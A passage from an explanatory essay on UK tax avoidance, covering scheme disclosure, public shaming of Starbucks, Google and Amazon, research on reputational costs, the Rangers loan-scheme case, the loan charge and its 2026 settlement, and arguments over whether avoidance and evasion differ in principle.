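HMRC has responded by using a power it gained in 2021 to register schemes without the promoter's cooperation. It had registered 48 this way by the end of 2024. It has also taken promoters to tribunals, with 14 successful challenges by September 2022, according to Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK 2020-21*. Ross Martin's *HMRC report use of marketed tax avoidance schemes* reports that one earlier win protected more than £40 million of tax and forced a promoter to name over 1,000 users.

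Official estimates suggest that marketed avoidance has shrunk. The March 2025 consultation put the tax lost through schemes sold to individuals at about £0.5 billion a year, down from £1.5 billion in 2005–06. Three months later, HMRC estimated the loss from marketed schemes at £0.2 billion for 2023–24, out of £0.7 billion for all avoidance. HMRC had changed its method, so the lower figure does not show a further fall. The estimates also depend on assumptions and expert judgement, and unreported schemes are the hardest to count. Disclosure may have contributed to the long decline, but over the same years Parliament passed the general anti-abuse rule and the courts defeated many schemes.

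### Does disclosure separate avoidance from evasion?

Evasion usually involves hiding something, so willingness to disclose might seem to separate avoidance from it. By that test, the surveyor is avoiding tax, not evading it, if she reports the scheme fully and then loses in court.

Disclosure is evidence of good faith only if it includes the facts that determine the tax. A reference number shows only that someone reported the scheme. The Hitch family, for example, could have given the tax authority their entire 999-year lease without mentioning the private arrangement that the tribunal inferred.

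An undisclosed scheme is not necessarily dishonest either. HMRC tells its staff that some avoidance has "quite correctly" not been disclosed, because it has no hallmark. An adviser might design a sound plan for a single client and have nothing to report. Even if a hallmark did apply and nobody reported the plan, the client would still be entitled to the tax saving, although someone might owe a penalty for the missing report.

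Suppose the surveyor's promoter wrongly but honestly decides that no hallmark applies. He tells HMRC nothing and gives her no number, but she still explains the scheme fully on her return. He has broken the reporting duty, but neither of them has evaded tax. A promoter who stays silent because he knows his clients' loans are fictitious and wants to hide them from HMRC could be guilty of fraud. The offence that the government abandoned in 2025 required no particular intent, so it could have covered both an honest mistake about the hallmarks and deliberate concealment, unless the promoter had a reasonable excuse.

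Accelerated payments have also changed what disclosure reveals about people's motives. Before 2014, reporting a scheme had few drawbacks, and even a cynical promoter might do it for protection against a fraud charge. Now reporting can mean that each user has to pay £27,000 in advance, which makes the scheme very hard to sell. Reporting is therefore better evidence of good faith than it was, but silence is weaker evidence of fraud, because a promoter may only be protecting his sales.

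## Public shaming of lawful tax avoidance

A DOTAS report goes to HMRC, so the public seldom learns which companies or people have used a scheme. After the 2008 financial crisis, campaigners, journalists and MPs began publicly naming companies. They often condemned arrangements that nobody had shown to be unlawful.

### From UK Uncut to the 2012 hearing

The British protest group UK Uncut began in October 2010, a week after the government announced deep spending cuts. Its supporters closed a Vodafone shop in London, claiming that HMRC had let the company off £6 billion of tax. Vodafone had settled its tax dispute with HMRC for £1.25 billion, and HMRC rejected the £6 billion figure. In December the protesters turned to Topshop, whose parent group had paid a £1.2 billion dividend in 2005 to its owner, Tina Green. She lived in Monaco and owed no British tax on the dividend.

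Starbucks became the best-known target two years later. Tom Bergin, a Reuters journalist, spent four months comparing the coffee chain's accounts with what its executives had told investors. He mainly found that Starbucks had paid £8.6 million of corporation tax on £3.1 billion of British sales over 13 years, according to The Baron's *How Reuters broke the Starbucks tax story* (2013). Tax Journal's *The public is losing trust* reports that the company had declared no British profit for the last three years, although its executives regularly called the business profitable. Bergin did not suggest that Starbucks had broken the law. The company replied that it paid its taxes "to the letter of the law", in a statement reproduced in Tax Research UK's *Starbucks ducks the question on its tax affairs* (2012).

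On 12 November 2012 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, questioned executives from Starbucks, Google and Amazon. Amazon routed its British sales through Luxembourg and had paid no UK corporation tax for the previous year on revenue of £3 billion, as The Independent's *Good bean counters?* had reported. Google said its Irish company, not its British one, sold advertising to British customers. According to UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on Google's tax avoidance* (2013), Google had a British turnover of $18 billion between 2006 and 2011 and paid the equivalent of $16 million in tax.

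The committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, told Google's witness that the MPs were accusing the company of being immoral, not of breaking the law. Accountancy Age's *Google, Starbucks and Amazon “immoral”, say MPs* (2012) reports that they also rebuked Amazon's witness for being unable to break down the company's sales and profits. Hodge called the low tax payments "an insult to British businesses and individuals who pay their fair share" in the committee's press release, reproduced in Tax Research UK's *What the Public Accounts Committee had to say about HMRC, Starbucks, Amazon* (2012). The MPs also feared that individuals and small firms would stop following the tax rules, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *MPs slate HMRC and big business for ‘outrageous’ tax avoidance* (2012).

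Three days after that report, Starbucks promised to pay about £10 million in tax in each of the next two years, whether or not it made a profit. It would do this by not claiming certain deductions, including the one for royalties. UK Uncut still protested in about 40 Starbucks shops that weekend. *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde, 2014) attributes the promise to damage to the company's reputation.

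### How a coffee chain can move its profit abroad

A multinational can reduce its British profit by having its British company pay other companies in the group. Starbucks told the committee in written evidence that its British company paid 6% of sales to its Amsterdam headquarters for the brand and for services such as product development. It also bought its coffee through a Swiss company in the group and paid interest on loans from within the group.

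Suppose a British coffee chain has sales of £400 million. It would make a profit of £30 million if it bought its beans at the market price of £20 million and paid nothing else to its group. The royalty rate below is Starbucks's, but the other figures are invented.

| Item | Effect on British profit |
|---|---|
| Profit before payments to the group | £30 million |
| Royalty of 6% of sales | −£24 million |
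| Mark-up of 20% on the beans | −£4 million |
| Interest at 5% on a £100 million group loan | −£5 million |
| Result | Loss of £3 million |

At the 2012 tax rate of 24%, the chain would have owed £7.2 million on the £30 million. It now owes nothing, while the group's foreign companies have £33 million of extra income, which may be taxed much less.

Companies in the same group must calculate their tax using arm's length prices, the prices that independent companies would have agreed. HMRC audited Starbucks for 2003 to 2008 and allowed it to deduct a royalty of only 4.7%. In the invented example, that rate would cut the deduction to £18.8 million and leave a profit of £2.2 million, on which the chain would owe about £530,000. No independent company sells the right to run Starbucks's British shops on the same terms, so HMRC and Starbucks had to negotiate over what the brand was worth.

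The 6% royalty doesn't explain all of Starbucks's losses. On annual sales of about £400 million, it would have come to roughly £24 million, but the company reported a loss of £52 million for 2009. Starbucks blamed rents, which took about 25% of sales in Britain and 10% in the United States. It said its American accounts showed a better result because they left out royalties and interest within the group. Even on that measure, its best British year was 2007, when its operating margin was 6%, and the royalty would have used up all of that profit.

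### Does publicity hurt companies?

Hanlon and Slemrod (2009), in *What does tax aggressiveness signal?*, examined share prices around the first press reports linking American companies to tax shelters. Prices fell on average, and the larger fall for retailers suggests that investors expected some customers to object. In an earlier draft, Hanlon and Slemrod (2007) compared this small reaction with falls of almost 5% after news of fraudulent financial reporting and about 9% after companies corrected their accounts.

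Investors may also react to news about a shelter because the company could lose its deductions and pay penalties. To isolate the effect on reputation, the draft examines three reports from Citizens for Tax Justice, an American campaign group, published in 1984, 2000 and 2004. Each gave tax rates for more than 200 companies without linking any of them to illegal conduct. Share prices showed no statistically significant reaction to the reports, and this is the more relevant result for lawful avoidance.

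*The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance* (Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock, 2014) studied 118 companies that had faced public scrutiny over tax shelters. It found little sign of departing chief executives, finance chiefs or auditors, lost sales, higher advertising costs or worse media coverage. Share prices recovered within a few weeks, and the companies went on avoiding as much tax as before.

A British campaign produced a different result. The law required companies to list all their subsidiaries, but about half of the companies in the FTSE 100 share index had not done so. In 2010 the anti-poverty charity ActionAid, which wanted to expose their subsidiaries in tax havens, reported them to the companies registry and threatened them with bad publicity. Nearly all complied within two years. Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde (2016) compared these companies with FTSE 100 companies that had already published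 full lists.

The 2014 draft covers the years 1997 to 2012 and 72 companies, 34 of which had come under this pressure. It estimates that the pressured companies' tax rates rose 3.7 percentage points relative to the others'. The published estimate is about 2.7 points, or roughly £17 million a year for a company with the draft's median profit of £618 million. The draft also found that, compared with the others, the pressured companies reduced the share of their subsidiaries in tax havens and were less likely to put new subsidiaries there.

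In the draft's simple averages, the pressured companies' tax rate rose only relative to that of the other companies. It went from 0.4 percentage points below the official UK rate to 0.6 points below, while the other companies' rate went from 2.7 points above to 2.0 points below. ActionAid may therefore have kept its targets from joining a general decline rather than made them pay more than before. The targets had also broken a disclosure rule, so the study does not measure what happens when campaigners criticise companies that have followed every rule.

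### Why the results differ

ActionAid's targets had chosen to hide their subsidiaries, which suggests that they were unusually worried about publicity. The American companies had been willing to use tax shelters, so they may have worried less. The studies also measure different things. A finance director can give up a tax saving for fear of a boycott that would not have happened.

Consumers seem to react less than managers fear. Asay, Hoopes and colleagues, in *Tax Boycotts*, found no convincing change in American shoppers' purchases or shop visits after bad news about a company's taxes. Starbucks's score in YouGov's surveys of British opinion fell sharply in 2012, but people may dislike a company and still buy from it. Yet in an Ernst & Young survey cited in the 2014 draft, 89% of the largest companies said they were concerned about media coverage of their taxes. Austin and Wilson (2017),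 in *An Examination of Reputational Costs and Tax Avoidance*, found that companies with valuable consumer brands avoided less tax, which is consistent with that concern but does not prove that it caused the difference.

In December 2015 Australia's tax office published the income and tax payable of 1,538 large companies, and it added 321 private Australian-owned ones the following March. Headlines focused on the roughly 36% of companies that had paid no tax, but the figures did not show why, and some may have done nothing wrong and simply made a loss. Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod (2018), in *Public Tax-Return Disclosure*, found that private companies subject to disclosure then paid slightly more tax, while listed companies, which also have shareholders who want lower tax bills, paid slightly less. Some private companies appear to have kept their reported income just below the threshold for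 publication.

Leaks of offshore records have also had mixed effects. In *A Leak in Paradise*, Bilicka and Traini (2026) found that affected companies reduced their presence in tax havens and paid higher dividends, but did not pay higher tax rates.

In 2021 the EU agreed on public country-by-country reporting, which requires multinational groups with revenue above €750 million to publish their profits and taxes separately for certain countries. Soffe and Incerti (2026), in *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, compared large listed European companies with smaller ones from 2019 to 2023, before most companies had published anything. They found no overall effect on tax rates, but rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points in energy, utilities and real estate. The increase was mainly among companies with published environmental and social ratings, which Soffe and Incerti treat as a sign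 of concern for reputation. Banks already had a more limited reporting duty and were exempt from the new one, and large banks' tax rates fell by more than 7 points.

The fall among banks suggests that publicity about some companies can protect others, since campaigners have limited time and had moved on to other industries. The rise in energy is harder to interpret because several governments imposed windfall taxes on energy companies in 2022 and 2023. Those taxes would not explain the rise in real estate.

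### Can a company deserve blame for obeying the law?

The MPs' charge of immorality needs an argument, because the law alone does not support it. One version runs as follows:

1. A company that trades in a country relies on services that taxes pay for, such as courts, roads and schools.
2. The legislature taxes profits so that companies making money there contribute to those services.
3. The company understands this purpose and deliberately arranges its affairs to defeat it.
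4. Other taxpayers must then pay more, or the public gets worse services.
5. People can deserve blame for knowingly shifting a cost onto others without a good reason, even if no law forbids it.
6. A company that does this can therefore deserve blame for lawful avoidance.

The argument doesn't require avoidance to be as bad as evasion, but it does depend on facts, especially for the third premise. A fair royalty for a valuable brand wouldn't support that premise in the way an invented mark-up on coffee beans would. Starbucks could also argue that it had a commercial reason to buy its beans in Switzerland, because 75% of the world's coffee was traded through there. MPs had evidence from former Google employees that the company's staff in Britain were selling the advertising. If they were right, Google's account of its sales was wrong, and the dispute was partly about what it legally owed.

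### Tax by law or by public opinion

The most common objection is that companies owe the tax that Parliament imposes, not what newspapers consider fair. HMRC said in a briefing that a company paying less than people expect is not necessarily avoiding tax, according to Tax Journal's *MPs set to question Google and Starbucks over UK taxes* (2012). Corporation tax falls on profits, not sales, so comparing Amazon's £3 billion of revenue with its tax bill does not show how much it should have paid. Starbucks's promise to pay £10 million a year illustrates the problem, because the company chose the sum rather than calculating it under the law.

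Critics can reply that blaming a company doesn't require calculating the tax it should pay. They can simply ask it to stop using an artificial price. *Shaming and Compliance* notes that public campaigns against global companies can also reach harmful conduct that falls between national laws. The reply works when critics can identify the artificial step, but not when they know only that the company's tax bill is small. Tax Journal's *Public anger over tax avoidance* adds that people might direct their anger at the tax system itself. A company may deserve blame for using a bad rule, and so may the legislature that keeps it.

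### Directors' duties

Another objection is that directors work for shareholders and have no right to give the shareholders' money to the state. Levine and Sansing trace a version of this to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that a business should lawfully maximise its profits, which would include lawfully avoiding tax.

British company law is less strict. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to do what they believe in good faith will promote the company's success for its members, and to consider the company's effect on the community and its reputation for high standards of conduct. In 2013 the law firm Farrer & Co advised the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, that directors have no positive duty to avoid tax. A board may therefore reject an artificial scheme because it thinks the risk to the business outweighs the saving. Section 172 would not easily justify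 large voluntary payments that bring the company no benefit, but Starbucks could defend its promise as a way to repair its reputation.

A duty to shareholders would not rebut the moral argument either. That duty might excuse an individual director, but the company would still have shifted a cost onto other taxpayers for its shareholders' benefit.

### Why consumer brands attract the blame

Campaigners can protest much more easily in a coffee shop than in the offices of an industrial chemicals company. Starbucks told MPs that its overall tax rate was nearly 33%, compared with a median of 18.5% for large American multinationals. If that comparison is fair, campaigners chose a company that paid a higher rate than most, although a high rate on American profits does not show how it treated its British profits.

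Criticism of one company can be accurate even if others that behaved the same way escape it. But the company may suffer far more than its conduct deserves, and less well-known competitors may benefit. ActionAid proposed a partial remedy in 2012, when it called for companies to publish accounts for every country where they operated (BBC News' *Starbucks 'paid just £8.6m UK tax in 14 years'*). This would give critics the same information about every large company, though the Australian and European studies suggest that they would still concentrate on some of them.

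### What changed in the law

A week before the hearing, the British and German finance ministers had made a joint appeal to the G20 group of large economies, according to Tax Journal's *Google, Amazon and Starbucks to face Public Accounts Committee*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then led an international project on profit shifting, which produced its main proposals in 2015. From 2016 large multinationals had to give tax authorities a confidential breakdown of profits and taxes by country. In 2015 Britain introduced a diverted profits tax, which newspapers called the "Google tax". It replaced this tax with a charge within corporation tax for accounting periods starting in 2026.

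The public anger probably made reform easier to pass, although it did not start this work. The clearest case is Australia, where Hoopes and colleagues think scrutiny of the published tax data "almost certainly" gave momentum to the diverted profits tax, which the Commissioner later tried to apply to PepsiCo. They also found that share prices fell for companies that had paid no tax, apparently because investors expected tougher laws rather than lost customers.

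In October 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for groups above the same €750 million revenue threshold. A group that pays 5% tax on £100 million of profit in a tax haven owes another £10 million in top-up tax. President Trump withdrew American support in 2025. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents, such as Starbucks, Google and Amazon, from top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits made outside their borders. These groups must still pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made within its borders. A companion plan, which would let countries tax more of the profits that multinationals make from local customers, has not come into force.

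About 6,000 multinationals have to publish their first EU country-by-country reports by the end of 2026. The reports must give separate figures for each EU member state and for countries on the EU's lists of problem jurisdictions, but they can combine most other countries. A group like Starbucks would therefore have to report its Dutch profits separately but could combine its British and Swiss profits.

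The minimum tax reduces the reward for shifting profit but does not remove it. Britain now taxes large companies' profits at 25%. At that rate, a £24 million royalty paid to a country with no tax would save the invented coffee chain's group £6 million without the minimum tax, provided the chain had enough profit to use the whole deduction. A 15% minimum tax on the royalty would reduce the saving to £2.4 million.

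## Disguised pay, the Rangers case and the UK loan charge

In June 2012 the Prime Minister, David Cameron, called the comedian Jimmy Carr's tax arrangements "morally wrong". Carr had used K2, a scheme that paid people largely in loans. Later that year a tax tribunal found for Rangers, a Glasgow football club that had also paid players and staff through loans. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that the club had owed the disputed tax. That year Parliament also enacted a special tax, the loan charge, on tens of thousands of people who had used loan schemes.

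### How a loan replaced a salary

An employee benefit trust holds money or shares for a company's staff. Many of these trusts are uncontroversial, but from the mid-1990s companies increasingly used them to pay bonuses free of income tax. *Independent Loan Charge Review 2025*, which the former tax inspector Ray McCann carried out for the government, describes the usual method (McCann, 2025). The employer put cash into an offshore trust and recommended which employees should receive some of it. The trustee was free to ignore the recommendation but almost never did. The trustee then lent the money to those employees at little or no interest, with no fixed date for repayment.

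Suppose a club wants to give a player £1 million. If it paid him a bonus, he would owe about £400,000 in income tax at the then top rate of 40%. If a trust lends him the money instead, he pays very little, because the law does not normally treat borrowed money as income. The scheme therefore needed a real loan on paper and a lender who would never ask for the money back. At Rangers, according to New Law Journal, the trustee would keep renewing the loan until the employee died. His estate would then repay it with interest, which would also reduce the inheritance tax due.

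The Revenue lost its first important challenge, *Dextra*, in 2002. The tribunal found that the trustee had a real choice about what to do with the money and that the loans were genuine, so the employees had received no taxable pay. The Revenue did not appeal on that point. In 2005 it won on a different one in the House of Lords, which ruled that the company could not deduct the payments from its taxable profits. Large companies became less interested in the schemes, but the finding on income tax stood, and the Revenue lost similar arguments in two more cases.

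### Rangers at four levels

The group that owned Rangers set up its trust in 2001. According to Tax Journal's *Practical issues outstanding following Rangers* (2017), companies in the group paid in more than £56 million over eight tax years, and the trust contained 108 smaller trusts for individual employees and their families. Mondaq's *Glasgow Rangers the big tax case* reports that more than 80 Rangers players and staff received about £47 million in loans.

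The First-tier Tribunal decided for Rangers in 2012, with one member dissenting, and the Upper Tribunal agreed in 2014. Both followed *Dextra*. By then, the company that had owned the club was in liquidation.

HMRC won for the first time in 2015, in Scotland's Court of Session. HMRC argued that the players had earned the money by working for the club, which had merely redirected their earnings to the trust. This argument shifted attention from the loans the players received from the trust to the money the club had paid into it.

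The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for HMRC in *RFC 2012 Plc (in liquidation) (formerly The Rangers Football Club Plc)* (2017), ending the case. Using the purposive method that judges had developed since *Ramsay*, Lord Hodge held that Parliament meant to tax the reward for an employee's work, and that the statute did not require the employee to receive it. A nurse who asks her hospital to send half her wages to her daughter still owes tax on all of them. Unlike the nurse, the players had no legal right to the money before the club paid it to the trust, but Law Gazette reports that the court held this made no difference. The club should have deducted income tax when it paid the trust, whatever happened to the money afterwards.

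According to the case digest *RFC 2012 Plc (Formerly The Rangers Football Club Plc) v Advocate General*, the judges did not treat the payments as shams. The trusts were real, but the scheme failed. Hodge thought the tribunal was wrong in *Dextra*, though he accepted that nobody had put the redirection argument to it. In *RFC 2012 Plc (in liquidation) (formerly The Rangers Football Club Plc)*, a British Tax Review commentary, Blackwell (2017) finds the court's general principles too obvious to dispute but their application "suspect".

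### What the earlier rulings were worth

HMRC maintains that loan schemes never worked. For trusts like the one at Rangers, this is legally correct, because a court's interpretation of a statute applies from the date the statute took effect. But a player who took a loan in 2005 could point to two tribunal decisions in his favour. His loan later went from successful to failed avoidance, although he had done nothing different, because HMRC found a better argument.

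The rulings are strong evidence that such a player was honest, since he believed what specialist judges were still deciding nine years later. But they do not show that he could count on keeping the money, because the government had warned in December 2004 that it might backdate legislation against schemes for avoiding tax on pay.

The rulings also protected fewer people than promoters claimed. Some tax barristers told McCann that Rangers would probably have won if the club had not written side letters about the trust arrangements. *Dextra* depended on a trustee with real discretion, and many later schemes had no such trustee.

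### From footballers to agency workers

From about 2005, promoters sold loan schemes to contractors and agency workers, including fairly low-paid staff in the National Health Service. Many contractors were looking for an alternative to IR35, complicated rules introduced in 2000 that taxed some people working through their own companies as if they were employees. An "umbrella" company employed the worker, collected the client's payment and typically kept 15–20% of it as a fee. It paid the worker roughly the minimum wage, less a little tax, and the rest as a "loan" every week or month.

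Promoters advertised take-home pay of more than 80%, but for someone earning much less than £50,000, the fee was about as large as the tax would have been. Earlier trusts had mostly paid bonuses to well-paid staff on top of a taxed salary, whereas people in these schemes lived on the loans.

Few of the workers McCann met had ever dealt with a trustee, and he doubted that some of the trusts existed. A promoter who invented a trust was using false papers and might be guilty of fraud, even though the worker believed them. The same weekly "loan" could come from an honest scheme that failed or from a dishonest one, and the worker often could not tell which.

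About 10,000 people were using such schemes by 2010. That December the government announced the disguised remuneration rules, which the directors in the gold bullion scheme later tried to escape. Parliament enacted the rules in 2011. They tax a loan to an employee from a trust or other third party as pay when the loan is made, but they did not recover tax on earlier loans. Scheme use dipped and then rose again, because promoters rewrote the documents so that the employer appeared to make the loan or the worker became self-employed.

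Judges also disagreed about the new rules. The First-tier Tribunal decided that the rules did not apply in a case brought by a company called Marlborough DP, but it later applied them in two other cases about essentially the same scheme. HMRC won the Marlborough case on appeal, and the Court of Appeal confirmed that result only in June 2025.

### The loan charge

The government announced the loan charge in 2016 and Parliament enacted it in 2017. It treated whatever a person still owed on these loans on 5 April 2019 as income of that tax year. It covered loans made since 1999, even if HMRC had never opened an enquiry and had run out of time to do so. HMRC expected it to affect up to 50,000 people. They could escape it by repaying the loans or, as HMRC hoped most would, by settling with HMRC beforehand for the years in which they had used a scheme.

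Adding several years of loans to one year's income, known as "stacking", could push people into a higher tax band. In an example from McCann's report, Jo earned £30,000 a year through a scheme for three years. The figures imply that about £13,000 a year was taxed wages and that the loans totalled £50,900. Jo was still earning £30,000, now fully taxed, when the charge took effect.

| | Taxed year by year | Stacked in 2018–19 |
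|---|---|---|
| Loans taxed at 20% | £50,900 | £16,350 |
| Loans taxed at 40% | None | £34,550 |
| Income tax on the loans | £10,180 | £17,090 |

Jo never earned enough in a year to pay the 40% rate, but stacking adds £6,910 to the income tax, an increase of about two-thirds. The stacked figure appears to leave out national insurance. If HMRC had also collected the roughly £6,100 in contributions that Jo should have paid in the three years, the year-by-year total would have been about £16,300, so settling early would have saved Jo less than the table suggests.

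Protests led the government in 2019 to ask Sir Amyas Morse, a former head of the National Audit Office, to review the charge. The government accepted 19 of his 20 recommendations. It exempted loans made before 9 December 2010, when it announced the disguised remuneration rules, and let people spread the remaining loans over three tax years. If Jo's salary had stayed the same, spreading would have cut the stacked bill to about £10,300.

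Morse also wanted to exempt loans made before April 2016 if the taxpayer had reasonably disclosed them and HMRC had done nothing. McCann found that Parliament wrote the test so strictly that few people could meet it. Workers who had let a promoter prepare their tax returns were probably the least likely to pass. The government rejected Morse's proposal to write off whatever people still owed after ten years of payments.

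### The McCann review and the 2026 settlement

By 2025 HMRC and most of the people affected had reached a stalemate. Of about 45,000 people subject to the charge, about 32,000 had not resolved their cases, and HMRC put their combined debt at about £1.7 billion. Since 2019 HMRC had agreed only about 800 settlements that included the charge, while spending around £31 million a year enforcing it. Half of those with a debt owed £21,000 or less. McCann records that ten people had taken their own lives, wholly or partly because of the anxiety the charge had caused.

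His report, published in November 2025, did not recommend repeal. He accepted that people owed tax, but thought the charge had gone too far and that HMRC had never offered terms many people could afford. He proposed taxing the loans year by year, dropping late-payment interest, and deducting roughly half of what workers had paid promoters.

HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025) accepted all but one of his recommendations and added a £5,000 reduction for everyone. The government estimated that most people's bills would fall by at least half and that about 30% would owe nothing. It capped the total reduction at £70,000 because some of the largest users had avoided more than £5 million each, and it excluded promoters who had used their own schemes.

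Jo's stacked bill had grown to £21,422 with interest by March 2025. Under the new terms, Jo starts with £16,287 of unpaid tax and national insurance for the three years, deducts £9,000 for promoters' fees and another £5,000, and pays £2,287. Someone who earned £200,000 a year through a scheme for the same three years gets only £70,000 off a bill of £316,390.

The Finance Act 2026 authorised the settlement, and the detailed regulations took effect on 5 August. HMRC gives everyone at least 90 days to accept an offer and most people longer (HMRC, 2026). Take-up is still unclear. When an MP asked in April how many people had settled since McCann's report, the minister gave no number and said HMRC had written to everyone it had identified as eligible. In a September press release, HMRC invited people to come forward but did not say how many had accepted, and it does not appear to have published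 a figure since.

### The people who had already paid

The settlement is open only to people who have not fully settled and paid. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which speaks for people who can't afford tax advice, warned in its *Finance Bill 2025-26 briefing loan charge settlement scheme* that this could leave those who complied worse off than those who delayed. HMRC's rules have the same effect on people part-way through paying. If Jo had already paid £10,000 towards the charge, HMRC would ask for nothing more but would not refund the £7,713 above the new settlement figure of £2,287. Someone with the same history who had paid nothing would now pay only £2,287.

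In March 2026 an MP asked the government to extend the terms to people who had already settled. Tomlinson (2026), in *Independent Review of the Loan Charge*, replied as Treasury minister that the government had commissioned the review to bring the matter to a close for those affected and to be fair to all taxpayers. HM Treasury's formal response attributes the exclusion of people who had settled to the review's terms of reference, which concerned those who had yet to settle. The Loan Charge and Taxpayer Fairness APPG, a group of campaigning MPs, had objected to that narrow scope when the review began (*Annual Report 2024 to 2025*, 2025).

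The government had been more generous after the Morse review, when many people who had settled for years before 2010 got their money back. It could argue that Parliament removed those years from the charge in 2020, whereas the 2026 discount applied to a debt that remained legally due, and a creditor who accepts less from one debtor does not owe the others a refund. But the government gave the discount partly because it accepted that the charge had treated people unfairly, and stacking was just as unfair to those who paid on time. The better defence is that the settlement is meant to persuade people to come forward, and refunds to people who have already paid would cost money without closing any more cases.

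### Was it fair to reach back?

Supporters of the charge point out that people received pay on which almost everyone else would have paid tax. After *Rangers*, they can add that the money was already taxable when people earned it, and that the government gave a warning in 2004. Technically, the charge was a new tax on debts that people still owed in 2019, and a borrower with a genuine loan could have avoided it by repaying. A worker who didn't know whom to repay, or had never expected to repay, had little basis for claiming that the payments were loans.

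The most persuasive objection concerns time limits. HMRC normally has four years to assess unpaid tax, six if the taxpayer was careless, and 20 if the taxpayer acted deliberately. The original charge covered loans going back 20 years, so HMRC could go back roughly as far as it can for deliberate wrongdoing, without having to prove any. McCann compares two people who avoided the same amount of tax in 2011, one through a loan and one another way. If HMRC had opened no enquiry, only the person with the loan had to pay.

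Showing that the tax was always due does not answer this objection, because a time limit matters only when someone owes something. The limits exist partly to make officials act while people still have their records and their money, but HMRC often did not. McCann found enquiries that had lasted over 15 years, and no substantial body of rulings on the contractor schemes, because HMRC had not taken them to a tribunal. In 2012 HMRC wrote to a promoter that his loan scheme did not need to be disclosed under DOTAS, and he used the letter to reassure customers. Eight years later, HMRC decided the letter was wrong. One worker who had joined because of it was still under enquiry after more than 12 years.

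The charge also went further than a court ruling could. HMRC could use the Supreme Court's decision in *Rangers* in cases that were still open, but not to reopen closed tax years. The charge as Parliament originally wrote it would have applied even to a Dextra employee who had won in 2002 and still had a loan in 2019, and only a concession by HMRC prevented that.

Morse's cut-off in December 2010 is a reasonable compromise. After that date, anyone who followed tax policy knew that the government meant to stop these schemes and had already warned that it might backdate a law to do so. The cut-off is fairer to a company director with a good accountant than to an agency nurse who signed up with the umbrella company her agency recommended. It also doesn't justify stacking, which HM Treasury says it intended as a way to push people into settling before April 2019. Stacking gave a tax calculation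 the effect of a penalty, and fell hardest on people who normally paid only the basic rate.

### Why workers paid and promoters mostly did not

The person who earns income owes the tax on it. An employer must normally deduct that tax from wages, and HMRC still tries to collect the loan charge from the employer first. But many umbrella companies were offshore, insolvent or dissolved, so the charge fell on the worker. A promoter who took a fee for helping to avoid the tax did not owe it, because he had not earned the worker's wages.

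HMRC could pursue promoters only through separate penalties, and many of these came late or were hard to collect. The penalty on people who enable abusive schemes, for instance, applies only to schemes they enabled from November 2017. In April 2025 a tribunal imposed a £1 million penalty on Industria Umbrella for failing to disclose a scheme, but the company was already in liquidation. McCann heard that one promoter had earned more than £100 million in fees and another more than £300 million. These figures are anecdotal, but even a fraction of either sum would have made a £1 million penalty a tolerable business cost.

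McCann took legal advice and concluded that there was an apparent case that promoters had mis-sold the schemes. Promoters had advertised the schemes as "low risk" and approved by barristers, and had presented a DOTAS number as if it meant HMRC had endorsed the arrangement. Some promised to pay for a legal defence and then disappeared. But by 2025 so much time had passed, and so many promoters had become insolvent, that few workers could hope to win compensation.

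HMRC also gave companies better terms than it later gave individuals. Between 2011 and 2015 it let employers with benefit trusts settle without interest, and in some cases treated unpaid tax as paid. The officials McCann met could not fully explain why HMRC offered contractors harsher terms in 2017. Former staff told him that their teams regarded these workers as "closer to tax credit debtors than tax avoiders".

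Not every worker was a victim. Some admitted to McCann that the schemes had seemed too good to be true, and the 5% of people with the largest debts owe 38% of the money. A consultant on £200,000 could afford independent advice and saved far more in tax than he paid in fees. That is a good reason to cap the reduction at £70,000, although the cap applies regardless of what a person knew.

The deduction for promoters' fees accounts for money that workers now owe tax on but did not keep. It reduces public revenue without recovering any of the fees, so a promoter beyond HMRC's reach keeps what he charged.

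## Is the distinction between avoidance and evasion principled?

Two workers in loan schemes could receive identical payments, one from an openly disclosed scheme that failed and the other from a fraud. The first would normally owe the tax, interest and perhaps a penalty, while evasion can lead to prison. Lawyers, philosophers and economists disagree about whether anything justifies such a large difference in treatment.

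### The argument from legality

One defence of the distinction relies on legal duty:

1. The law requires people to pay the tax it imposes.
2. An evader owes tax and does not pay it.
3. An avoider does not owe the tax she saves, because the law does not impose it.
4. Breaking a legal duty is wrong in a way that keeping within it is not.
5. Evasion is therefore wrong in a way that avoidance is not.

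When an avoider acts, it is often impossible to check the claim that she owes nothing. McBarnet calls the legality of a scheme an "unanswerable question" until somebody wins or loses in court. If the surveyor's scheme of circular loans fails in court, she has owed the £27,000 since the tax fell due. She has therefore broken the same duty as an evader, even if she could not have known it.

In *Thomas v. Bridges* (2014), Lane Thomas, a Louisiana resident, set up a company in Montana, which has no sales tax. The company bought a $350,000 motorhome from a Louisiana dealer and registered it in Montana by post, though neither Thomas nor the vehicle had ever been there. Louisiana's tax on vehicles fell due "at the time of registration", and Thomas argued that this meant registration in Louisiana. About $35,000 was at stake. The state accused him of fraud and won before a tax board, but three courts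 ruled for Thomas, partly because officials had pursued him rather than the company that owned the motorhome. Colorado, under its own laws, had obtained more than a dozen criminal convictions over similar registrations.

Tax Research UK's *Tax and morality* (2013) argues that avoidance can no longer be equated with legality because of Britain's general anti-abuse rule. This overstates the rule's effect, since the rule makes tax due on only some schemes and does not make them crimes.

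A defender could say instead that an avoider honestly believes she owes nothing. That may be true, but the argument would then depend on her honesty, not on what the law required.

### A duty to read the law fairly

The argument from legality also assumes that people have a moral duty to obey tax law. Philosophers have never agreed whether anyone must obey a law simply because it is the law. The usual grounds for a duty to obey tax law are that taxpayers benefit from public services and rely on other people to pay their share.

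Anyone who accepts a duty to obey the law must accept that it covers the law as judges interpret it. Judges read a tax provision in light of its purpose, earlier rulings and any anti-avoidance rules. A taxpayer who chooses the most favourable meaning the words can bear, and ignores that context, is obeying only part of the law.

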